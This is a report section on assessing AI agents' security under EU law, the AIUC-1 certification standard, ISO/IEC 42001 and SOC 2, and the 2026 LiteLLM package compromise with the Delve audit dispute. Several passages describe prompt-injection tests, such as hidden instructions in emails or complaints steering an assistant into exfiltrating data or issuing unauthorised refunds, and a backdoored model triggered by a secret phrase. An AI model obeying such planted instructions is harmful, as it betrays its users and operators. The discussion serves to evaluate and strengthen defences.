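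Some changes to the assistant are easy to classify. A filter that blocks one route for stealing data is a security fix. Letting the assistant send email without approval is probably a substantial modification, because it gives an attacker a new way to get text out. A new version of the rented model is much harder to classify. The assistant's functions and permissions stay the same, but it may be more or less likely to follow a hidden instruction, and the company can only find out by testing it.

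The manufacturer decides whether a change to its product is substantial. If a notified body examined the product, the manufacturer must tell it about changes that may affect conformity, and those changes need additional approval. If the manufacturer assessed the product itself, it also carries out any reassessment, and it has an obvious reason to call the change minor.

Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements until someone substantially modifies them, so a supplier could avoid them for a while by not improving an old product. This would be difficult for AI suppliers, whose customers expect frequent upgrades.

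The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and described in the original assessment do not count as substantial. For example, the company could plan to retrain its hiring assistant every month on new applications and set limits on how far its accuracy may fall. This is practical if the plan is specific. A plan that permitted "periodic improvements to the model" would make the reassessment requirement nearly meaningless.

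ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008 proposes continuous assessment instead of a single examination. The supplier or auditor defines a measure and a threshold for each requirement. Software then collects evidence from the AI system at regular intervals or after a change, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

Suppose the company sends its assistant 200 newly written hostile emails whenever the model changes, and the assistant fails if more than five succeed. If a new model raises the true success rate of such attacks from 1% to 4%, the test will detect the problem about 81% of the time. If the rate stays at 1%, the assistant will still fail in just under 2% of runs, which seems an acceptable rate of false alarms.

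Continuous assessment works less well for requirements that are hard to measure, such as whether the assistant's purpose justifies its access to the finance folder. The hostile emails also need regular updating. Neither EU law currently accepts continuous assessment in place of its own procedures, so a supplier would have to do both.

### The case for compulsion and the objections

The best argument for mandatory assessment is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. A legal requirement covers even suppliers that have never tested their products, so it could change behaviour where there is the most room for improvement. It also helps customers who lack the bargaining power to demand security from a large supplier.

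Most companies must meet the law's requirements but do not have to get an independent check, so a careless company can assess itself carelessly. Whether such a company improves will depend on how often and how well authorities inspect products, and there is no enforcement record to judge by yet.

Critics can object that the cost falls hardest on small firms. A four-person company has to assess risks, write documentation and usually supply updates for five years, much like a company with thousands of engineers. For small enterprises, the act provides for a simplified documentation form, lower fees from notified bodies and an exemption from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* also announced practical guidance for businesses of all sizes. These measures reduce the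 paperwork more than the engineering, because lawmakers wanted to cut administrative costs without lowering the level of protection.

Open-source developers have a related worry, since many maintain widely used packages in their spare time. The act exempts people who publish software without making money from it. Foundations and similar organisations that support commercially important projects have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and face no fines. The manufacturer that puts a free package in a product is mainly responsible for checking it. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written, which many companies do not do today. Maintainers may still get many questionnaires from manufacturers that want reassurance.

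There may also be too few assessors. Member states could begin approving notified bodies under the act in June 2026, and the Commission wants enough of them in place by 11 December, according to Stanislavova. Harmonised standards should reduce demand, because makers of browsers and other class I products can assess themselves if they follow the standards fully.

That solution depends on the standards being ready in time, and the first one came out less than 13 months before the main requirements apply. If the standard for password managers is late, every maker of a password manager will need a notified body at about the same time. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards organisations don't produce the standards, but this is a last resort and would also take time.

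The EU has already chosen another solution for the AI Act, which is to postpone the high-risk requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers did this partly so that companies would have the necessary standards first. The delay spares companies from guessing what "appropriate" cybersecurity means, but it also means that Article 15 will not apply to suppliers of hiring assistants for another 16 months.

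## AIUC-1: certifying AI agents by audit and testing

EU law will let the supplier of an ordinary AI office assistant assess its own product, so a customer who wants an outsider to attack the assistant before adopting it has to look for a voluntary scheme. One is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that combines an audit of the supplier's documents with adversarial tests of the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the standard, also sells insurance for AI agents.

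### Why an insurer wrote a standard

AIUC, a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. According to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC approved, the start-up's founders came from the AI company Anthropic, and it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often its customers will claim and how much each claim will cost. Car insurers have decades of accident records. AI agents have a short history, and last year's losses may reveal little about an agent that has since got a new model. An insurer can partly make up for this by inspecting the agent. If the insurer knows that the agent cannot issue a refund above €100 and resists most hostile messages, it can make a rough estimate. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they backed a laboratory that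 tested electrical equipment and later became Underwriters Laboratories.

The standard also helps suppliers sell agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC-1 is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", a certificate that suppliers can show to buyers who ask about security.

### Six domains and 49 requirements

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 requirements of the January 2026 version, in six domains:

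| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 7 | Keep one customer's data out of another customer's answers |
| B. Security | 9 | Have outsiders test the agent's resistance to prompt injection |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test for harmful answers before release |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Block unauthorised tool calls, the agent's requests for other software to act |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Name the person responsible for each significant change |
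| F. Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

Many of these have little to do with security breaches. An agent that gives a customer rude or off-topic answers has a problem under domain C, even though nobody has compromised it. Domains A, B and D are the best starting point for a buyer who cares mainly about security.

According to the software vendor Aguardic, all seven of AIUC-1's data and privacy requirements are mandatory, but some of its nine security requirements are optional. Two certified agents may therefore have different security controls, and a buyer would have to read the audit reports to find out. The version of the standard also matters, because AIUC updates it every quarter, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

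AIUC-1 is stricter about independent testing than EN 304 223, which only recommends it. Requirement B001 calls for qualified outsiders to test the agent against prompt injection and other hostile inputs. Five more requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. These cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's scope, risks the customer has defined, hallucinations and tool calls.

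### The audit, the tests and the life of a certificate

The supplier and the auditor first agree which agents to assess. Schellman says a supplier with several agents usually starts with the riskiest. Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which of its tools and data sources to include. If the company in the running example had its assistant certified without the connection to email, the certificate would not cover the route that an attack like EchoLeak needs.

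AIUC has already written a definition that could help. Its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposes that an "agentic system" may include the models, prompts, tools, permissions and human oversight. If AIUC-1 required suppliers to include all of these by default, they would have to explain anything they left out.

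The auditor then examines documents and records. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified supplier, groups this evidence into operational practices, legal and governance policies, and technical implementation. For the company's assistant, the evidence might include the policy on using customers' data for training, the plan for handling a breach, the settings that limit which folders the assistant can open, and a sample of its logs. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, the British standards and certification company, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

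AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so the quality of a certificate depends heavily on its testers. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, says that certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. According to Zeltser, documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements, particularly those in domains C and F that involve a lot of judgement.

According to Fin, suppliers fix any problems found in the audit or tests before receiving the final report and certificate. A supplier with a weak agent may therefore just take longer to pass. The repairs improve security, but a buyer would still want to know whether the agent resisted nearly every attack in the first round of tests or needed three rounds of repairs. The final report includes test results, so the buyer should ask whether it includes those from before the repairs.

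After certification, AIUC repeats the technical tests each quarter and the auditor returns each year. Quarterly testing is more frequent than the annual minimum in a draft requirement for AI systems from HITRUST, another certification body. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC does not seem to have published the score at which an agent loses its certificate, or how long a supplier has to repair an agent that fails a retest.

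Three months is also a long time between tests of an AI product. If a supplier replaces the model the day after a retest, customers may use the new one for almost three months before an outsider tests it. If changes happen at random times, the average wait is about six weeks. Until then, AIUC-1 relies on the supplier, which must test any change that needs formal approval before releasing it.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a long list of changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model version, different prompts, more tools, wider permissions and weaker human oversight. AIUC generally prefers repeating only the tests that the change affects. This is sensible advice for any buyer, who could put the same list in its contract instead of waiting for the next quarterly test.

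### An unauthorised refund, from requirement to result

AIUC's submission also gives a hypothetical example of how a requirement leads to a test. Suppose the company sells online shops a version of its assistant that answers shoppers' questions and can issue refunds of up to €100. Requirement D003 calls for safeguards against tool calls that take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or make decisions outside the agent's scope.

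The evidence for D003 has four parts: the configuration that lists the tools the agent may use and checks its requests (D003.1), a limit on the rate or value of transactions (D003.2), a record of the agent's tool calls (D003.3), and human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4), which is optional for the supplier. An auditor can verify most of this without talking to the agent, for example by submitting a €101 refund directly to the payment software and checking that the software rejects it.

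Testers then try to misuse the agent (D004.1). One might ask for a refund on somebody else's order, and another might hide an instruction in a complaint about a late parcel. Suppose they make 500 attempts and 12 get past the model. The payment software rejects nine of these because the amount is too high or the order belongs to another shopper. The other three go through and cost the shop €210.

AIUC does not give the threshold that determines whether this is a pass, and LatticeFlow's list of requirements contains no thresholds either. In AIUC's example, the report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retest, and the institution using the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

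A single threshold may not suit every agent. Many shops would accept three bad refunds in 500 hostile attempts, but a bank could not accept the same rate for large transfers. Testers could instead set a threshold for each agent before testing and print it on the certificate. If they set it after seeing the results, they could easily decide that whatever rate they found was acceptable.

If the supplier blocks the three successful messages and the testers send the same 500 again, the agent will probably pass the retest, even if a slightly reworded version of each message would still work. New attacks of the same types would show whether the supplier had fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples.

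### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation behind the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the routines by which an organisation decides how to develop and use AI. It does for AI what ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An auditor might check that the company assessed the risk of connecting its assistant to the finance folder, that someone with authority approved the decision, and that the company reviews it regularly. The auditor does not have to test how the assistant responds to a hostile email.

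| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object | The organisation's management of AI | A service company's controls | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who approves the examiner | An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States | Licensing authorities for accountants | AIUC |
| Hostile tests of the agent | Not required for certification | Not required for the report | At least quarterly |

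A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in any stranger's email, as long as the company followed its own routines. AIUC-1 has the opposite weakness, because a certificate for one agent gives buyers little information about the supplier's next agent, whereas good routines might improve both. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check for ISO/IEC 42001 as well. Fieldguide has both certificates and a SOC 2 Type II report, but getting all three is probably easier for a company that sells to auditors than for most.

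### The combined report with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC gained a partner with much more standing among auditors, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which governs SOC 2. AICPA announced the partnership on 18 October, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Audit & Assurance* page, and presented it as an answer to urgent demand for AI assurance. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents.

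For the company's assistant, the SOC 2 part could show that former employees lost their access on time and that someone approved changes to the software, while the AIUC-1 part could show how the assistant reacted to hostile messages. Buyers often need both because an attacker may use either an old account or a malicious email.

Only licensed independent accountants (CPAs) can issue SOC 2 reports, and AIUC-1 audits require accreditation from AIUC. A firm presumably needs both credentials to provide the whole combined report. Schellman and Sensiba qualify, since both are accounting firms. Sensiba (2026) announced its full AIUC-1 accreditation on 4 November. BSI is not an accounting firm, so it would probably need a partner for the SOC 2 part.

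*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The accounting profession's rules require the accountant to be independent of the client, but they do not cover AIUC, which runs the tests and can sell the client insurance.

The SOC 2 half of the combined report may also change soon. Ten days after the announcement, AICPA proposed an update to the criteria that accountants use for SOC 2 and opened a public consultation on it (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Early combined reports may therefore be hard to compare with later ones.

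There seems to be no public count of certified firms, but the scheme is probably still small, because three companies in or near the accounting business each claim a first. Fieldguide announced its certificate in May 2026 as the first for an AI platform for audit and advisory work. KPMG calls itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms with an AIUC-1 certified AI capability. In November the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn a certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

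### Skills, access and standards

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examines what a sound market for such audits would need. It identifies a shortage of skills, limited access to information, immature standards and too little research into new assessment methods. AIUC-1 addresses some of these problems better than others.

An assessor of AI agents has to understand software security, language models, auditing and often the client's industry, and few people know all four. AIUC-1 divides the work, so an accountant can check the policies while AIUC's specialists test the agent by attacking it. This lets more firms take part, but the auditor may be unable to tell whether AIUC's tests were adequate. The roadmap's preferred long-term solution is to certify or register the assessors themselves. As first steps, it proposed a group of experts to draft a code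 of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether proprietary systems are secure and reliable. A voluntary certificate gives suppliers a commercial reason to allow these checks, unlike an audit they did not request. But most suppliers use another company's model and cannot give an assessor access to its training data or weights. AIUC-1 requires them to check the model provider's practices, and this check may consist mostly of questionnaires.

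AIUC argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether an agent is under control, because so much depends on the agent's tools and permissions. That is right, but testing the finished agent has limits too. If someone had poisoned the model to misbehave only when it reads a particular phrase, testers could send thousands of hostile messages without ever using that phrase.

The roadmap urged caution about certifying AI products soon because a certificate is only as good as the standard behind it. International standards take years to write, while AIUC can revise its own every quarter, which suits a field where attackers constantly invent new methods. However, a company with a commercial interest in the outcome can also weaken a standard quickly, and outsiders would have to compare the versions to notice.

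### Who gains from an accurate test

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser credits the critic Zack Korman with the argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings.

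AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument has some merit, because an insurer has to pay valid claims, whereas the rating agencies did not have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond failed.

AIUC's incentive to test accurately depends on how much of the losses it bears. Insurance start-ups often design and sell policies while a larger insurer pays most of the claims. As an invented example, suppose AIUC could earn €60,000 by certifying and insuring a weak agent that will cause €200,000 in insured losses on average. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would expect to lose €140,000 and should refuse the certificate. If another insurer paid 90% of them, AIUC's share would be €20,000 and it would make €40,000. Anyone relying on the founders' argument would need the real figures.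 The larger insurer would also want accurate tests, but it might need several years of claims to discover that the tests were inaccurate.

The incentive is absent when a certified supplier buys no insurance from AIUC, because AIUC then earns the fee without having to cover claims. It is also weaker for harm that the policy excludes. A customer whose confidential documents leak may lose far more than the insurer pays out.

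Insurers also risk facing many claims at once. Many agents use the same few models, so one new kind of prompt injection could work on dozens of certified products in the same week. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to encourage monitoring of such shared dependencies. The risk of simultaneous claims gives insurers a strong reason to look for new attacks before criminals do.

Large buyers may also press for stronger tests. KPMG says the scheme's consortium has more than 250 security leaders from large companies, up from the roughly 60 Schellman mentioned. Their employers would suffer if a bad agent passed, so these leaders have reason to object to weak tests, provided they see enough of the results.

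The auditors also have incentives, because the supplier chooses and pays them. Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants fear the push for high volumes of SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity, and the dispute over the compliance start-up Delve raises the same concern. Accreditation is supposed to limit this risk. The accreditation body ANAB, which accredited Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001, does not sell insurance to Sensiba's clients, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1 itself and gains when they bring in more suppliers.

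AIUC would also have a conflict of interest if it designed repairs for suppliers' agents and then tested the results, though explaining why an agent failed would raise little concern. International rules forbid accredited certifiers of management systems from consulting for the organisations they certify, because people tend to approve of their own advice. The simplest remedy would be for another organisation to accredit the auditors and retest a random sample of certified agents.

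### Missing loss data and new attacks

AIUC does not seem to have published any figures on incidents or insurance claims among certified agents. Data from a small number of agents would show little about whether certification reduces incidents. If 100 certified agents went a year without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3% a year, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If certification cut the annual rate from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 certified agents and as many similar uncertified ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

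AIUC's own claims records may never provide that comparison, because if it insures only certified agents, it has no claims from uncertified ones. It could still use the records to check its tests, by comparing the losses of certified agents that did very well with the losses of those that barely passed. If the losses were similar, the tests would be measuring the wrong things. AIUC has also proposed that financial institutions use a common system to classify AI incidents and near misses by cause, consequences and the control that limited the damage. It could set an example by publishing its own data in that form.

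Without such data, the main evidence for a certified agent is its test results, which are easy to overrate. If an agent resists all 1,000 hostile messages in a test, its true failure rate for messages of that kind could still be around 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 such messages would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The test would still be valuable because it rules out a failure rate as high as 5%, but it does not show that the agent is safe from an attacker who keeps trying.

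This calculation also assumes that the attacker's messages resemble the test messages. AIUC bases its scenarios on real incidents, so they should be good at finding weaknesses that attackers have already used, but they reveal much less about methods that nobody has tried yet. EchoLeak got past several defences that Microsoft had built against known attacks, and a test made up of those attacks could easily have missed it.

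Limits outside the model depend less on predicting the attack. If the payment software blocks every refund above €100, it will block a €5,000 refund no matter how someone persuaded the agent to request it. A buyer worried about new attacks may therefore find the part of an AIUC-1 report that lists what the agent can do more useful than the score.

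## The 2026 LiteLLM compromise and its disputed certificates

AIUC-1 is too new to have a public record of failures among certified products, but there is a recent case involving two older standards, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to AI models from different suppliers, and the company that makes it displayed both standards on its website. The company had prepared for its audits with help from a start-up called Delve. Six days before the attack, an anonymous author had accused Delve of faking compliance, though as far as anyone knows the timing was a coincidence.

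### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

The attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free scanner for finding software vulnerabilities. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, said someone used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of it on 19 March, TechInformed reports. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in the system that built and released its software.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in that system. It did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it could fetch a malicious one. All the steps shared one environment, so Trivy could reach things it did not need. That environment also held long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.

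The attackers could use those passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. They did not change LiteLLM's source code, so a customer who read all of it would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM's developers trusted Trivy, PyPI accepted uploads from anyone with LiteLLM's password, and users trusted whatever PyPI listed under LiteLLM's name. Some users had not chosen LiteLLM themselves, because it was installed along with another package. The malicious code collected passwords from users' machines, which could let the attackers publish under more names. Three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, according to Datadog Security Labs.

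LiteLLM was scanning for vulnerabilities, a practice that the NIST framework recommends and auditors like to see, and the attackers got in through the scanner.

### How users found the malicious releases

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. The malicious code had a bug that crashed McMahon's computer, and without that bug the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

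According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. Thirteen users reported it. The package was available for about two and a half hours by this account, but for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM explains the difference, but PyPI runs the index and probably has the better records.

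PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while InfoQ reports over 40,000. Neither figure shows how many victims there were, since automated systems often download the same package many times a day.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. Users who had pinned an older version were safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers of its hosted service and users of its official ready-to-run image were also safe, because neither relied on the malicious packages.

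### The breach at Mercor

The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told The Record, a security news site, that it was one of thousands of companies affected. There does not seem to be a public list of the others, and Mercor has an interest in saying it was not alone.

About four terabytes of data leaked, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on court filings and the hackers' claims. Roughly three terabytes were recorded job interviews and identity documents. The data may also include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

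The route from LiteLLM to Mercor's files is still unclear. Security Magazine reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed the breach, while a different group, TeamPCP, had put the malicious code into LiteLLM. Lapsus$ may have got Mercor's passwords from TeamPCP or found another way in.

Meta paused its work with Mercor. According to HR Dive, contractors filed at least four class actions in a California federal court in April, claiming that Mercor had failed to protect their data. Mercor disputes the claims.

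### The accusations against Delve and its reply

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar audits. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM's website still displayed its two credentials on 25 March, the day after the attack.

The accusations come from DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, a very long post by an anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's customers. The author compared notes with users at other customers and studied a leaked spreadsheet and leaked audit reports. The main allegations are that:

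- Delve gave customers ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the customer.
- More than 99% of its customers in the previous six months went to one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.
- Customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any of the work.

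The author admits their company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because nobody had time to rewrite them. If the account is true, some customers knew at least part of their paperwork was false.

Delve denies faking anything. On 20 March it said that it does not conduct audits and that only independent licensed auditors issue the reports. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologises that Delve grew too fast and says that it is removing some audit firms from its network and has stopped any automation that interacts with audits. But Kaushik also calls the posts a smear campaign by an attacker who bought Delve's service under false pretences and stole its data.

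The allegations could be true even if someone stole the data. Kaushik's account implies that the leaked spreadsheet came from Delve, although Kaushik says the posts take data out of context. Delve has a better defence on templates, because draft policies are normal in this industry and a small company has no reason to write its password policy from scratch.

The disagreement is about what the auditors did next. An honest auditor would ask whether the board meeting in the minutes took place and whether staff followed the policy. The auditors' working papers should show whether they did, but nobody seems to have published them.

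### What had followed by late 2026

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Sherry writes in the business magazine *Inc.* that technology firms were also distancing themselves from Delve. They had good reason to do so even if the accusations were false, so their reaction is not evidence that anyone faked an audit.

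LiteLLM left Delve within a week of the attack. It announced on 30 March that it would repeat both certifications with Vanta, another compliance software company, and find independent auditors.

One of the lawsuits over the Mercor breach names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants alongside Mercor, according to a Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The complaint calls the anonymous author a whistleblower, but the complaint is also an accusation, and repeating a claim in it does not strengthen the evidence for that claim.

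As of early December 2026, there does not seem to be any public court ruling, criminal charge or regulator's finding on whether Delve or its auditors faked reports. No one has publicly shown that LiteLLM's own audits were false, either. The allegations describe how Delve treated its customers in general, so LiteLLM could have been an exception.

### What a genuine audit could have caught

A careful, independent auditor examining LiteLLM in February 2026 might have prevented the attack, depending on what the auditor was required to check.

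SOC 2 leaves the choice of controls to the company, and its criteria mostly describe results, such as restricting access and managing the risk from suppliers. ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 controls, but the company decides which ones apply and justifies leaving out the rest. Neither standard goes into much detail about how to publish a software package. The NIST profile and the European standard are more specific in places:

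| Control | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | What SP 800-218A adds | What EN 304 223 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned components | Cover supplier risk and changes to software; the company decides whether to pin | Checking the origin and integrity of outside components, but no rule that every tool needs a fixed version | Secure supply chain processes, again without a rule on pinning |
| Protected publishing passwords | Cover access to passwords; the company chooses the method | Separate, protected development environments | Dedicated development environments with limited access |
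| Signed releases | Leave this to the company | A way for users to verify that a release is genuine | Published hashes for model components, which may not cover a gateway |
| Fast detection | Cover monitoring and incident response; the company sets the speed | Continuous monitoring of the development environment | Logs and an incident plan; analysing the logs is only a recommendation |

If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy properly, its system would have kept using the old, safe version. But an auditor could easily have missed a badly pinned component. The attackers took over some of Trivy's version labels, so a system that asked for a familiar label could still have received malicious code. PyPI therefore recommends identifying a component by its hash, which an attacker cannot reassign.

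Supplier reviews might not have helped either. Companies often compile their supplier lists from contracts and invoices, and a free tool like Trivy has neither. SOC 2 has a criterion on managing vendors, but an auditor who worked through such a list could have missed Trivy.

A company that pins its packages and never updates them will also miss security fixes. PyPI suggests a "cooldown" as a middle ground, in which a developer's machine refuses any package newer than, say, three days. This would have protected LiteLLM's users with almost three days to spare. But ordinary users reported the malicious versions, and if everybody waited, PyPI would have to rely more on the researchers who scan new packages. PyPI also advises letting urgent security fixes skip the wait.

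A good audit would probably have had its best chance of finding a weakness in how LiteLLM protected its publishing passwords. Suppose LiteLLM's written control was that only authorised staff could publish releases. A mediocre auditor would ask for the list of people with access, confirm that they all still worked there and pass the company. A better one would ask which programs could read the password and discover that a vulnerability scanner was among them. Both would have carried out a real audit of the same control. ISO/IEC 27001's annex includes separating development, testing and production, which should at least prompt an auditor to ask which programs have access.

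LiteLLM is now moving to short-lived credentials, which PyPI offers through its Trusted Publishers service. A thief has to use such a credential almost immediately, whereas the stolen password worked until somebody cancelled it.

LiteLLM began signing its ready-to-run images after the attack. A signature would have exposed the malicious packages only if users had checked it and LiteLLM had kept the signing key away from the scanner. An ordinary hash published on PyPI would not have helped new users, because PyPI would have computed it from the attackers' file.

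LiteLLM could have found the attack before its users did. After the attack, its staff compared about 20 earlier releases with the source code each was supposed to contain. An automated check of this kind on every new release could have raised an alarm within minutes, because the attackers' versions matched nothing in the source code. None of the four documents specifically requires this check.

PyPI is also trying to respond faster. It blocked telnyx automatically after reports from trusted users, but such blocking can't start until somebody notices the problem, and the whole process still took 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than for LiteLLM.

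A genuine audit might have prevented the attack, but it could also have legitimately passed LiteLLM, and the audit's scope makes a pass more likely. Companies usually buy a SOC 2 report to reassure paying customers, so the auditor may only have to examine the paid service, and the attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service. Such an auditor would have had little reason to ask how the company published its free package.

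The repairs were not especially hard. Within three days of the attack, LiteLLM had replaced its passwords, pinned some of its build tools and started to separate the steps of its release process. This suggests that the work had not been done earlier mainly because nobody had insisted on it. An auditor with the right checklist could have insisted on it.

### Auditors that the audited company chooses

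Even a perfect checklist is useless if the auditor does not want to find problems. A start-up usually buys a SOC 2 report because a large customer asked for one. The start-up chooses the auditor, pays the fee and wants a clean report quickly. The customer relies on the report but has no say in choosing the auditor. ComplianceHub.Wiki makes this point about Delve and notes that the buyers of these reports may not bear the risk if the reports are wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may face the legal consequences.

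A compliance platform can make the problem worse by sending many customers to the same auditor. Suppose an audit firm charges €4,000 for a yearly report. Failing a client that found the firm independently might cost it €4,000 a year. But if a platform that dislikes failures sends the firm 300 clients, being strict could cost it €1.2 million a year.

Competition on price also leaves less time for checking. DeepDelver's company reportedly paid $6,000 for SOC 2 preparation, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole fee went to the testers, they would earn $30 an hour, far below what skilled testers normally charge. A customer offered such a deal should suspect that much of the work will not be done.

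Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, argues that SOC 2 has become a box-ticking exercise and that buyers are partly to blame. Many ask only whether a supplier has a report, so a careful auditor's work earns no more than a careless one's. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, likewise warns of a gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier's systems.

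The accounting profession already has rules against this. Firms must be independent of the client, and most American firms that do such work must also let another firm review a sample of it every three years. If the allegations are true, these rules were too weak or too slow to stop hundreds of bad reports.

The simplest reform is to separate audit preparation from the audit itself. Delve now promises customers direct contact with their auditors, and LiteLLM said it would look for independent auditors. Separating the two roles removes the platform's influence but not the client's, since LiteLLM will still choose and pay its auditors.

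A stronger reform would take the choice of auditor away from the client. Companies could pay a standard fee into a pool, and auditors would be assigned from it at random. An auditor could then fail a client without losing future work. But somebody would have to run the pool and set the fee, and a random auditor might know little about AI software. Large customers could do something similar by naming a few audit firms whose reports they accept, as long as those firms did not depend on any one platform.

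Surprise checks may be the cheapest option. If an outside body redid a random 5% of audits from the original evidence, an auditor who had faked 100 reports would have a 99% chance of having at least one checked. The checkers would have to confirm, for example, that a board meeting happened, not just that the file contained minutes. They could also compare reports from different companies. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's customers got nearly identical reports, which a buyer who sees only one could not notice.

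Making auditors liable to the customers who rely on their reports would also encourage care. But it would raise prices, and auditors might respond by writing more disclaimers instead of doing more tests.

These reforms would make auditors more honest, but an honest auditor might still not ask what the scanner could read. To get auditors to ask, the standards or the companies' own controls would have to be more specific.

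### Two incidents among hundreds of customers

LiteLLM was displaying two credentials on 23 March, the day before its software became unsafe to install, so a displayed certificate does not rule out a compromise. What the case shows about genuine certification is less clear, because it depends on whether LiteLLM's audits were real. If they were, they failed to prevent an attack that used fairly basic weaknesses. If they were fake, LiteLLM was in effect uncertified, and the compromise is evidence only against fake audits.

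TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Delve had also handled the certifications of Context AI, a start-up that disclosed an incident in the spring. Two cases in a few weeks don't show that Delve's customers suffer incidents more often than similar companies. If Delve had 500 customers and 2% of similar companies suffered a serious incident each year, about ten of its customers would have one every year even if its audits were as good as anyone's. Journalists were also looking for Delve's name by then, and would have had less reason to report who had certified any other victim.

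## Cyber Essentials and HITRUST: two schemes that publish incident figures

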